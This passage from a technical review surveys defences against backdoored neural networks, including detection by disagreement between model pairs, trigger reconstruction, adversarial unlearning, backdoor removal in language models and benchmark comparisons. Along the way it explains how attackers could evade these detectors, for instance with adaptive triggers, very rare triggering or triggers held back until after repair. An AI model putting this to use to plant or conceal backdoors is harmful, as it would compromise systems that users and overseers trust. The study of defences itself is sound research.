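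For a given p, the share of triggered images in the quarantine set depends on the ratio t/c, which is about 11 here. This is another reason not to insist on a complete repair. A harsher repair might raise t to 100%, but if it also doubled c to 12%, the ratio would fall to about 8 and the triggered share would shrink. For a rare attack, reducing ordinary disagreements helps more than raising t. At p = 1%, raising t to 100% would increase the triggered share from 10% to 14%, while halving c would increase it to 18%.

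Veldanda and colleagues varied p for the sunglasses network and found that the full defence reduced attack success almost to zero once more than 4% of inputs were triggered. By the calculation above, about two-thirds of the quarantine set would be clean at 4%, so the retraining evidently works even with many clean images in the set. They ran this test on only one backdoor, and their main tests assume that 20% of inputs are triggered.

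They argue that the attacker faces a poor choice between attacking very rarely and attacking often enough to reveal the trigger. That is true for an attacker who needs many successes, but someone who wants to get past a face-recognition check once can stay far below 4%.

The labels in the quarantine set could help with rare attacks. At p = 1%, the suspicious network would give about 20 of the first 200 quarantined images the same label. The labels of the other 180 would probably be spread over many of the 1,283 people it recognises, so the cluster of 20 would stand out. NNoculation doesn't include this check, which would be less useful with few classes or with an attack that has no single target class.

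### Searching the training data

A defender who has the poisoned training set can compare the networks on it instead. Yoshida and Fujino run the training data through the backdoored network and its distilled student, and use differences between the two networks' classifications to identify the images the attacker tampered with.

The same formula applies, with p as the poisoned share of the training set. In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack, that share was only about 50 images in 600,000. If the networks disagreed on 6% of clean images, the defender would flag roughly 36,000 clean images and at most 50 poisoned ones.

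Flagging clean images by mistake matters less here than in deployment, because the defender can delete everything flagged and still have 94% of the clean data. Missing poisoned images is the bigger problem. With t = 65%, about 17 of the 50 would stay in the training set, and a network trained on it might still learn the backdoor. A partially repaired network is therefore less useful for cleaning a training set than for collecting examples of a trigger.

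Clean-label attacks are probably harder to find this way, because their poisoned images are labeled correctly and a student without the backdoor may also predict those labels.

Wu and colleagues reverse the comparison in BeDKD. They retrain a copy of the suspicious model on wrong labels, using distillation to preserve the backdoor. For each training example, they then compare the probabilities that the copy and the suspicious model give to the recorded label. A small difference suggests that the example is poisoned, since the backdoor is what the two models still have in common. They set the cut-off using a few clean examples.

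### Looking for agreement

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) also compares two networks, to screen inputs to a deployed network that may contain a backdoor. It makes a copy of that network, called a "backdoor expert", which keeps the backdoor but loses much of its ability to classify ordinary images. If the two networks agree on an input, the input probably carries the trigger.

The defender makes the expert by moving the label of each clean image to the next class and fine-tuning the copy on these wrong labels for one epoch. The learning rate has to be low. At 0.0001, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 50 points while attack success hardly changed, but at 0.001 both could fall to about zero. The first stage of RNP, Li and colleagues' pruning method, relies on a similar effect.

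Since the expert still recognises some ordinary images, Xie and colleagues use probabilities rather than labels, and add a third network fine-tuned on correct labels. If ỹ is the suspicious network's label for input x, the score is

P_repaired(ỹ | x) / P_expert(ỹ | x)

The system rejects inputs with low scores. In practice, Xie and colleagues adjust the formula slightly because the networks' probabilities aren't fully reliable.

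Here is an invented example for a network whose target class is "speed limit". The suspicious network gives that label to all three signs.

| Input | P_repaired | P_expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| Stickered stop sign, good repair | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stickered stop sign, weak repair | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the repaired network also labels the sign "speed limit", so NNoculation's rule would not quarantine it. The score is still far below the ordinary sign's.

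Xie and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 attacks and 2,000 clean images. The average area under the curve for detecting triggered inputs was 99.0%, where 50% is chance. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 92.3%. An input-specific trigger gave the worst result, still working 16.3% of the time.

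These figures imply that the method rejects about 92% of triggered images and 1% of clean ones. With these rates, the quarantine formula gives a triggered share of 96% at p = 20%, 79% at 4% and 48% at 1%. These shares are much better than the illustrative values for NNoculation, but the two methods were tested on different datasets and attacks.

Xie and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from scores on the clean set, but the defender has already trained two of the networks on those images. That training probably makes the images look less suspicious than new ones, so the system could reject more than 1% of ordinary inputs. Setting aside some clean images for choosing the threshold would avoid this problem. The 5.1% attack success rate also counts every rejected input as a failed attack, although the system gives no label for it, so a car that rejects a stickered stop sign would still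 need another way to decide whether to stop.

An attacker who knows about the expert can build one too and look for an alternative trigger that works on the suspicious network but not on the expert. Against alternatives to a blended trigger, the average area under the curve was 57.6%, not much better than chance. In the worst setting, it was 36.4%, and the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time before the defence. The trigger in that setting was more visible, equivalent to completely covering about 59 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

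BaDExpert's rank among current detectors is unclear. *TED++* (2025) names two other detectors, TED and IBD-PSC, as the most effective recent defences of this kind.

### Language models

*SpecGuard* (2026) applies the disagreement principle to text generation. Some systems speed up a large language model by having a smaller "draft" model propose the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. If a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, its output shifts towards the attacker's response while a clean draft model keeps proposing ordinary text, so the large model accepts fewer proposals.

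Tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter draft model covered four attacks. Triggers lowered the acceptance rate by 0.452 to 0.508, and the area under the curve for a single query ranged from 0.929 to 0.974. The draft model was already clean, so the defender didn't need to repair anything, but did need a second model from a trusted source.

*SpecGuard* rightly stresses performance at low false-alarm rates. If the scores for clean and triggered queries followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 would catch only about half of the triggered queries at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one query in a hundred were triggered, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

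### When the comparison fails

If the backdoor survives in both networks, they give triggered inputs the same wrong label and the defender sees no disagreement. Veldanda and colleagues found that neural attention distillation left their two-part trigger working 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. The distilled network would disagree with the original on only about 1% of triggered images. Hong and colleagues found that data-free distillation often passes the backdoor to the student, which creates a similar risk.

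Xie and colleagues measured how much a bad repair can harm detection. When they used only a fine-pruned network to check the suspicious network's labels, the area under the curve averaged 58.6% across attacks and was 10.1% for BadNets. A value so far below 50% means that triggered images usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones. Fine-pruning had left the BadNets backdoor working 100% of the time while lowering clean accuracy by more than ten points, so the pruned network probably assigned higher confidence to the attacker's label than to many correct labels. Adding the backdoor expert raised the average to 96.3%, although the result for one input-specific attack was only 66.6%.

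*Lie Detector* (2025), which compares two models to find out which one has a backdoor, can have the same problem. One of its tests fine-tunes both models on clean data and flags a model if its attack success rate falls by more than 20%. Some backdoors weaken less than that. When Zhu and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to a model backdoored with a blended trigger, the attack success rate fell by only about 15 points, which would not have been enough to flag the model.

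Even when the repair works, the triggered inputs can be far outnumbered by ordinary errors, which are more common on harder tasks. On ImageNet, NNoculation's original network was 71.88% accurate and its repaired one 69.14%. Two networks that are each wrong on almost a third of images could easily disagree on far more than 6% of them.

Other detectors have the same difficulty. The tests in *DetectViT* (2026), a detector for image transformers, use data in which 5% of inputs carry the trigger. They include SCALE-UP, an older method that brightens an image and checks whether its label stays the same. In three of these tests, SCALE-UP caught 85% to 92% of triggered images but also flagged 31% to 65% of clean ones. With 5% of inputs triggered, only 7% to 13% of the flagged images would carry the trigger.

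The disagreement rate can also change after deployment. Suppose the defender repaired a car's traffic-sign network using daytime photographs, and the car then drives at night. The two networks may disagree more often on dark images. If c rose from 6% to 20%, the triggered share of the quarantine set at p = 4% would fall from 31% to 12%.

There is little direct evidence on how such changes affect detection with pairs of networks. The closest evidence comes from *RPP* (2026), in which three single-network detectors, including SCALE-UP, generally found fewer poisoned examples as class sizes became more unequal.

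A change in conditions also makes an attack harder to recognise. A defender who has measured c on held-back clean images can compare it with q, the share of all inputs that enter quarantine. If c has stayed the same, at least (q − c)/q of the quarantine set carries the trigger. With c = 6% and q = 17.8%, that is 66%. But if night driving had raised c to 17.8%, the defender would see the same quarantine rate without any attack.

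Looking at some of the quarantined images would often show whether they contain a trigger, since a recurring sticker or pair of sunglasses is easy to spot. Image warping would be harder to recognise.

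## Retraining on generated triggers with correct labels

A defender who has images containing the trigger can label them correctly and train the network on them. This targets the backdoor more directly than training on clean images does. Clean images that the network already classifies correctly produce only small gradients. But when the network confidently labels a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "speed limit", that image produces a large gradient. The image also activates the backdoor's neurons, so the gradient reaches their weights.

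The trigger is difficult to get. A defender can search the network for it or learn it from captured inputs. Alternatively, they can train against the most damaging perturbation they can calculate, or plant their own trigger and hope that removing it also removes the attacker's.

### Searching the network

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for a patch that sends every image to the same class. A small sticker is enough to do this for the attacker's target class, whereas other classes should need a much larger change. For each class t, the search covers part of every clean image x with a pattern Δ:

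x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel stays as it was, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

averaged over the clean images. The first term is low when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The second penalises large patches, since |m| is the sum of the mask values. The search adjusts λ as it goes so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.

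This gives one patch per class, and the defender checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose a network has seven classes and the patches have sizes 12, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median size is 80, and the patches' median distance from it is 20. Wang and colleagues multiply that median distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divide each patch's distance by the result. The smallest patch scores 68 / 29.7 = 2.3. The defender marks a class as a target if its patch is small and scores above 2.

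To remove the backdoor, they fine-tune the network for one epoch on a 10% sample of the original training data. They add the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these images and keep the correct labels. The table compares this with two alternatives: fine-tuning on the same kind of sample with no triggers, and fine-tuning with the attacker's real trigger instead of the reconstructed one. The first four networks have BadNets backdoors, and the last two were backdoored by an attack that uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons.

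| Network | Attack success, no defence | Clean images only | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 98.54%, 97.69% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 96.51%, 92.91% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% | 0% | 97.50%, 97.90% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 95.69%, 97.38% |
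| Trojan, square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% | 0% | 70.80%, 79.20% |
| Trojan, watermark | 97.60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71.40%, 78.80% |

The BadNets rows are strong evidence that retraining on correctly labelled triggers works, because a single epoch on clean images alone hardly affected those backdoors. The Trojan rows are much weaker evidence, since clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues also had more clean data than the usual 5%, and for PubFig they used the whole training set.

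The search depends on the trigger being small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger to about a fifth of the image in the traffic-sign network, the target class no longer stood out. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces.

The test also works only if most classes are untouched. If three of the seven classes in the example were targets, with patches of 12, 14 and 16 instead of 12, 60 and 70, the median distance would rise to 30 and the smallest patch would score only 1.5. In the traffic-sign network, detection became unreliable with more than eight target classes out of 43. But the reconstructed triggers were still good enough for retraining. When all 43 classes were targets, retraining on all 43 triggers lowered average attack success to 2.83%. A defender with enough compute can therefore skip the test and retrain on a patch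 for every class.

When several triggers share a target class, the search must be repeated. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class. One search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rate of each trigger to below 5%.

### Generating many possible triggers

A network often responds to many patterns besides the one the attacker used. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3 × 3 pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and searched for it several times from different starting points. The resulting patterns varied widely, and many worked better than the original. One network with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the checkerboard with its colours reversed. Retraining on one reconstructed pattern can therefore leave the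 network vulnerable to the others, including the attacker's.

Qiao and colleagues therefore train a small generator, G, that turns random numbers z into a range of working triggers. It minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · I

F is the average probability that the network gives to the target class for images with the generated trigger. The first term is zero once that probability reaches β, so making the triggers stronger doesn't reduce it further. I is an estimate of how varied the triggers are, and α sets its weight. The generator produces only a few similar patterns if α is too small, and many of the patterns don't work if it is too large.

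The defender runs this for each class to find the target class, then fine-tunes the network on clean images, adding freshly generated triggers to about 1% of them and keeping the true labels. Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white patterns, which represent all 512 possible ones if patterns that differ only by rotation, reflection or colour reversal count as the same.

With β set to 0.9, attack success averaged 3.4% and was 5.9% at worst. Retraining on the real trigger gave an average of 2.4%. With a single reconstructed trigger, attack success ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, so the generator's main benefit is avoiding the cases where attack success stays high.

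The method assumes the defender knows the trigger's approximate size. These tests used 8,000 clean images, and the method did poorly with a larger trigger. When Veldanda and colleagues tried it on their sunglasses network and supplied the target class, attack success fell to 1.88%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 97.89% to 77.64%.

### Learning the trigger from captured inputs

NNoculation avoids assumptions about the trigger's size and shape by using the inputs that an attacker sends. By this stage it has a quarantine set of 200 images on which its two networks disagreed. Veldanda and colleagues first tried subtracting the average clean image from the average quarantined one. This worked for a trigger that adds the same pattern in the same place, but it worked poorly when the position varied.

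Veldanda and colleagues used CycleGAN, a 2017 design for translating one kind of image into another, such as photographs into paintings. They trained it from scratch on the 200 quarantined images and 500 clean ones. It learns to translate clean images into ones like those in quarantine by adding the trigger.

CycleGAN has two generators. G turns a clean image x into one that could have come from quarantine, and R turns a quarantined image q back into a clean one. Each has an opponent, called a discriminator, that tries to tell generated images from real ones. If D is the probability that G's discriminator assigns to an image being a real quarantined one, the standard adversarial loss is the average of

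ln D(q) + ln(1 − D(G(x)))

The discriminator is trained to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If most quarantined faces wear sunglasses, the discriminator can easily identify a face without them as fake, so G learns to add them. R and its discriminator have a matching loss in the other direction.

The adversarial loss alone would let G ignore its input and produce the same convincing face in sunglasses every time. The cycle-consistency loss discourages this by requiring each image to survive a round trip:

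‖R(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(R(q)) − q‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. R can't recover the original face unless G keeps enough information about it, and the simplest way to do that is usually to change only the part with the sunglasses.

The discriminator only checks whether an image looks like a member of a group, and the round-trip loss compares an image with its own reconstruction. The defender therefore doesn't need pictures of the same person with and without the sunglasses trigger, which the quarantine set is unlikely to contain.

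The true labels come from the clean set, so the defender never has to label the quarantined images. If x is a labelled photograph of person 12, then G(x) should show person 12 wearing sunglasses, and it keeps the same label. The defender then fine-tunes both networks on the generated and clean images and redeploys them as a pair.

For the sunglasses backdoor, training on the generated images lowered attack success to 0%, from the 35.22% left by noise retraining. It also lowered clean accuracy from 94.18% to 92.03%.

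### How NNoculation compares

Veldanda and colleagues compared the full defence with fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse on eight backdoors. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy. For networks with three triggers, the attack success shown is that of the most successful trigger. An asterisk means that Neural Cleanse could not find the target class and was given it.

| Backdoor | No defence | NNoculation | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
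|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all-to-all | 95.91%, 97.76% | 0%, 96.21% | 2.17%, 91.31% | Failed |
| Square and triangle together | 99.9%, 87.71% | 2.31%, 84.14% | 42.28%, 78.77% | 99.82%, 88.59%* |
| Post-it note | 99.82%, 95.46% | 0%, 93.01% | 24.12%, 92.25% | 12.39%, 95.24% |
| Photo filter | 90.06%, 95.08% | 3.24%, 92.3% | 3.79%, 88.38% | 28.99%, 95.8% |
| Sunglasses | 99.98%, 97.89% | 0%, 92.03% | 30.12%, 91.40% | 38.09%, 95.74%* |
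| Lipstick | 91.51%, 97.19% | 0%, 93.15% | 1.67%, 91.58% | 28.44%, 97.14%* |
| Three triggers, one target | 100%, 95.84% | 1.86%, 92.37% | 68.3%, 91.61% | 8.7%, 93.37%* |
| Three triggers, three targets | 100%, 95.93% | 1.2%, 91.48% | 13.8%, 90.36% | 95.7%, 94.18%* |

NNoculation did better than fine-pruning on both measures in every row. Neural Cleanse kept more clean accuracy wherever it produced a result, but left much more of the backdoor.

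The comparison favours NNoculation in one respect, because it learned from 200 captured inputs while the other two methods had only clean images. The CycleGAN stage added very little in two cases, because noise retraining had already reduced the all-to-all backdoor to 0% and the photo filter to 3.28%.

These results don't include robust accuracy, so the repaired network may still misidentify people who wear the sunglasses.

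The defence also worked on ImageNet, where the trigger was a red square. The CycleGAN stage lowered attack success from 43.45% to 0% and clean accuracy from 69.14% to 68.27%. Attack success still fell to 0% when the defence used a quarter of the usual clean set.

An attacker with several triggers might save one until after the repair. Veldanda and colleagues simulated this with the network that has three triggers and three targets. The attacker first used lipstick and highlighted eyebrows, and retraining cut the success rate of both to 0%. The success rate of the unused sunglasses trigger fell from 13.77% to 6.67%. When the attacker switched to sunglasses, a second round of quarantine and retraining removed that trigger too, and clean accuracy fell only from 91.51% to 91.31%. A second round works only if the two retrained networks still disagree about the new trigger, and disagreement becomes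 less likely as both improve.

### When the examples are wrong

Clean images in the quarantine set make it harder for CycleGAN to learn to add the trigger. If most quarantined faces have no sunglasses, the discriminator will classify many generated faces without them as real, so adding sunglasses does less to reduce the generator's loss. In the sunglasses tests, Veldanda and colleagues began to see good triggers in the generated images when about 6% of incoming inputs were triggered. With the illustrative disagreement rates used earlier (65% for triggered images and 6% for clean ones), about 41% of the quarantine set would then carry the trigger.

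A generated image without a trigger does little harm if its label is correct, because it is then a clean training example. This may be why the defence worked with just over 4% triggered inputs, before the generated sunglasses looked convincing.

The greater danger is that a generated image will have the wrong label. Clean images on which two networks disagree tend to be difficult, perhaps dark or blurred, and CycleGAN may learn to make other images dark or blurred. If it obscures a face or gives it someone else's features, the original label is no longer correct. The cycle-consistency loss makes this less likely but can't prevent it, because R could learn to reverse the change.

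When the full defence had only a quarter of the usual clean face images, the sunglasses attack still succeeded 33.71% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 85.58%. Poor generated images could explain part of this, but the defence also had much less clean data for retraining.

A low attack success rate with a generated trigger is weak evidence that a repair has removed the backdoor, because the generated trigger may differ from the real one. In the Trojan network with a square trigger, Neural Cleanse produced a mask less than a tenth of the size of the real one and in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues used this reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to prune. After they had pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender doesn't have the real trigger, so they could measure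 only the first rate.

Retraining on a wrong trigger can also reduce the network's accuracy on the target class. A search for the smallest patch that makes the network classify every sign as a speed-limit sign may find one that looks like part of a real speed-limit sign. Training the network to ignore that patch would make it worse at recognising speed-limit signs. Song and colleagues cite work by Hsieh and others in which unlearning a backdoor reduced accuracy on the target class more than on other classes and required an extra step to restore it.

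### Training against the worst disturbance

A defender can also train the network to resist any change below a certain size, without finding the attacker's trigger. This approach draws on work on adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with a small, calculated change that makes a network misclassify them. Networks without backdoors have adversarial examples too, but each change usually works on only one image, while a fixed trigger works on nearly all images.

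Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore look for a single disturbance δ that does the most damage across the whole clean set. Their method, I-BAU, solves

min over θ of [ max over δ of H(δ, θ) ], where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) and ‖δ‖ ≤ C

The inner search raises the loss on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class. The outer step changes the weights θ to lower that loss, which amounts to training on the disturbed images with their true labels.

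The obvious approach is to alternate between the two steps, finding the worst δ and then updating the weights as if δ were fixed. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing way of finding δ, attack success fell slowly and erratically. The worst disturbance changes whenever the weights do, and a short search never quite finds it. I-BAU allows for this by using the full gradient:

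∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term treats δ as fixed. The second estimates how δ would change in response to new weights. If the search had found an exact maximum inside the limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero and the second term would vanish. It matters because practical searches stop early. I-BAU estimates the response from second derivatives:

dδ/dθ ≈ −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

Computing the inverse exactly would be too expensive, so an iterative solver approximates it.

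The table gives some of the attack success rates for CIFAR-10, where the defender had 5,000 clean images. The smooth trigger is a pattern designed to be hard to see.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28% | 96.66% | 8.76% | 12.30% |
| Blended | 99.78% | 89.78% | 33.96% | 12.96% |
| Smooth | 99.24% | 9.44% | 46.88% | 18.30% |
| All-to-all | 85.02% | 66.46% | 82.88% | 10.46% |

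I-BAU wasn't the best method for every trigger, but it had no severe failures. Not looking for a target class helped it against the all-to-all attack. It also worked against seven triggers aimed at seven different classes, reducing average attack success to 12.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.18% on traffic signs. With 100 clean images, it lowered a watermark trigger's success from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

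I-BAU's objective fits triggers that add the same pattern to every image. Image-warping and input-specific triggers don't do this. Zeng and colleagues include both in case studies, but the objective gives no guarantee against them.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows a different disturbance for each image and trains only on adversarial examples that could be related to the backdoor. Ordinary adversarial training targets every mistake that a small disturbance can cause, which lowers accuracy and makes progress against the backdoor uneven.

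SAU compares the network under repair with the original suspicious network. Suppose the trigger makes the original call a stop sign "speed limit". If the attack still works after repair, both networks must give the sign that same wrong label. Disturbances that fool only the repaired network, or that fool the two networks into different labels, can't be a working trigger for that sign. When the trigger works on every image outside the target class, the goal is to minimise

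R_clean(θ) + λ · (1/n) · Σ max over δᵢ of 1[ h(xᵢ + δᵢ) = h₀(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

R_clean is the error rate on clean images, and h and h₀ are the labels from the repaired and original networks. The bracket is 1 if some allowed disturbance makes both networks output the same wrong label, and 0 otherwise. Counts have no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute.

If the attacker's trigger is among the allowed disturbances, its success rate can't be higher than the average in the second term. Wei and colleagues consider this requirement mild because triggers are supposed to be hard to notice. The requirement is much harder to meet for sunglasses or a Post-it note, because a limit large enough to include them would also allow changes that hide or alter the object. The network would then have to classify images whose labels no longer make sense.

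The repaired network can also satisfy the objective's second term by giving a triggered image a different wrong label, which lowers attack success without raising robust accuracy.

### Planting triggers in order to remove others

With a language model, the defender can plant a trigger and so know both the trigger and the correct response from the start. This helps against an attacker only if training the model to ignore one trigger also makes it ignore others.

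*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports partly encouraging results from six models in the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, each with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors, and each backdoor was triggered by a different sequence of three rare words. The eight effects were switching the output to French or German, making its tone positive or negative, changing it to capitals or lower case, and producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

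To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the examples they inserted the trigger but left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to continue the text normally after the trigger. The same amount of training without triggers left all the backdoors working.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent in every model, and in this one they still worked almost every time after the researchers removed a different kind of backdoor. Even removing one of them didn't reliably remove the other.

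Transfer also occurred between backdoors from different stages of training. Gaperon's developers had planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers added the other six later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing one of those six, the lower-case backdoor, weakened both language backdoors. This matters because an attacker's backdoor would normally be in the model before the defender adds one.

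To find out why some removals carry over, the researchers measured how much each part of the model changed its response to a trigger. They compared the changes caused by removing another backdoor with those caused by removing the trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the two sets of changes were, the less of the backdoor remained, and average rank correlations were between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Qwen and Llama models. Attack success usually stayed high until the changes were fairly similar, then dropped quickly. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger.

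All the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text. A trigger made from a writing style or an ordinary phrase might still work after this retraining. The researchers also note that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.

They propose removing an attacker's backdoor by planting new ones after the attack, but they didn't test this as a complete defence. Huang and colleagues came closer in their experiments on tool-using agents, where the defender planted a second backdoor in a model that already had a hidden one and usually ended up removing both.

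## How reliably each method removes different backdoors

Li and colleagues found that neural attention distillation (NAD) lowered a blended trigger's success rate to about 4%. *TARE* tested NAD, ordinary fine-tuning and fine-pruning on eight networks with a blended trigger, and at most one of the 24 repairs brought the rate down to 5%. Both results can be correct, because the studies used different networks (about 85% and 93% accurate before repair) and different settings. A ranking based on the figures in each method's own paper would largely reflect such differences. To compare methods fairly, researchers have to run them on the same backdoored networks.

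### Seven methods on the same networks

*TARE* used BackdoorBench to train CIFAR-10 networks with 10% of the training images poisoned, then repaired copies of each network with different methods. A repair counted as a removal if attack success fell to 5% or less and clean accuracy stayed within 20 percentage points of its starting value.

The table shows how many networks each method cleared. Where there is no exact count, it shows whether the method cleared at least half.

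| Method | BadNets | Blended | Image warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11 of 11 | 0 or 1 of 8 | at least 5 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning | 11 of 11 | 0 or 1 of 8 | at least 5 of 8 |
| NAD | 11 of 11 | 0 or 1 of 8 | at least 5 of 8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 8 of 11 | under half | half or more |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 11 of 11 | half or more | half or more |
| I-BAU | 11 of 11 | half or more | half or more |
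| Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) | 11 of 11 | half or more | half or more |

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD also failed against LF, a smooth pattern spread over the image; FTrojanNN, which alters the image's frequencies; and Refool, the reflection attack. Across these triggers and the blended one, the three methods removed the backdoor in one of 69 attempts. Against SIG, a clean-label attack, they removed it in 12 of 15.

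BadNets is one of the two attacks that papers test most often, but in these results, performance against it is a poor guide to performance against other attacks. Six of the seven methods performed the same against BadNets but differed against the blended trigger, possibly because of how they work. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD learn only from clean images, and Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch. I-BAU and SAU train against damaging changes to the image, so they can affect a backdoor that clean images barely activate.

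ANP's row is too favourable. BackdoorBench sets its pruning cut-off by measuring attack success on triggered test images, which a defender doesn't have.

The 33 successes against BadNets come from 11 networks, each repaired in three ways, so they aren't independent trials. A method that succeeded on all 11 networks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

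### Small changes that reverse a result

How the attacker trains the network can matter as much as the choice of repair. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate gradually to almost zero during training, but it keeps the rate at 0.01 throughout for image-warping backdoors. *TARE* swapped the two schedules and repeated fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Attack | Removals, falling learning rate | Removals, constant learning rate |
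|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33 of 33 | 15 of 33 |
| Image warping | 33 of 33 | 21 of 24 |

For both attacks, the backdoor was harder to remove when the learning rate had stayed constant during the original training. This may be because the fine-tuning also ran at 0.01. That rate is a large increase for a network whose learning rate had fallen almost to zero, so it can move the weights a long way, whereas a network trained at 0.01 to the end just gets more training at the same rate. Veldanda and colleagues start their search at the original learning rate and go up, which should help with networks trained at a constant rate. A defender who doesn't know the original rate can't easily tell which kind of network they have.

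The network's design matters too. On VGG19, an older design without ResNet's shortcuts, the same three methods removed the warping backdoor in 12 of 15 attempts with the falling rate and in 6 of 12 with the constant rate.

The repair's own settings can matter even more. In a separate experiment, *TARE* trained 14 ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets backdoor, this time poisoning 5% of the training data. It used its own implementations of the defences, and the clean set was again 5% of the training data.

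| Method and setting | Networks cleared, of 14 | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 | 61.3% | 91.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Fine-pruning, 20% pruned | 10 | 6.2% | 31.8% |
| Fine-pruning, 30% pruned | 14 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Fine-pruning, 40% pruned | 14 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
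| NAD | 13 | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| ANP | 3 | 50.9% | 96.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 14 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning has the worst result in the table at a learning rate of 0.01 and one of the best at 0.05. Almost any new method would look like a large improvement over a fine-tuning baseline that used the lower rate.

In the earlier experiments, Iwahana and colleagues pruned a fixed 20% of neurons, and BadNets survived at 100%. In the fine-pruning rows here, pruning 20% failed on four of the 14 networks, and pruning 30% failed on none. The amount of pruning therefore matters, but it's unlikely to fully explain why BadNets survived, since 20% was enough for most of these networks.

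ANP cleared only three networks, whereas it had cleared all 11 in BackdoorBench. Here it stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by two points, a rule that a defender could follow in practice. When the researchers pruned a fixed 20% instead, ANP cleared five of eight networks and destroyed two. The different cut-off probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments, although the networks also differed.

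The same repair settings can give different results with different software and networks. With BackdoorBench's settings, the researchers' own version of fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one of eight networks, compared with 11 of 11 in BackdoorBench itself.

Pruning methods may be especially sensitive to such changes because they choose neurons by indirect signs, such as low activity, sensitivity to disturbance or large weights. Iwahana and colleagues argue that these signs often match poorly with how much the trigger changes each neuron. If so, a method could work well on networks where its sign happens to identify the neurons the trigger changes most, and fail on others.

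### Attacks that never took hold

A low attack success rate after a repair is little evidence that the repair worked if the attack hardly worked beforehand. *TARE* counted a network as backdoored only if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. With BackdoorBench's usual settings for image warping, three of 11 networks fell short, with rates of 37%, 64% and 75%. Their clean accuracy was normal, so only testing them with the trigger showed that the attack was weak. A study that trained just one network would have had a more than one in four chance of getting a network like these.

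The same attack can also take hold in one study and fail in another. With 1% of the training data poisoned, BadNets failed the 90% test in all five *TARE* networks. At the same poisoning rate, Min and colleagues' BadNets backdoor took hold so well that it survived ordinary fine-tuning.

Abad and colleagues report attack success before any defence, averaged over several poisoning rates. These are their figures for ResNet-18:

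| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.91% | 97.41% | 79.66% |
| Blended | 100% | 51.24% | 84.67% |
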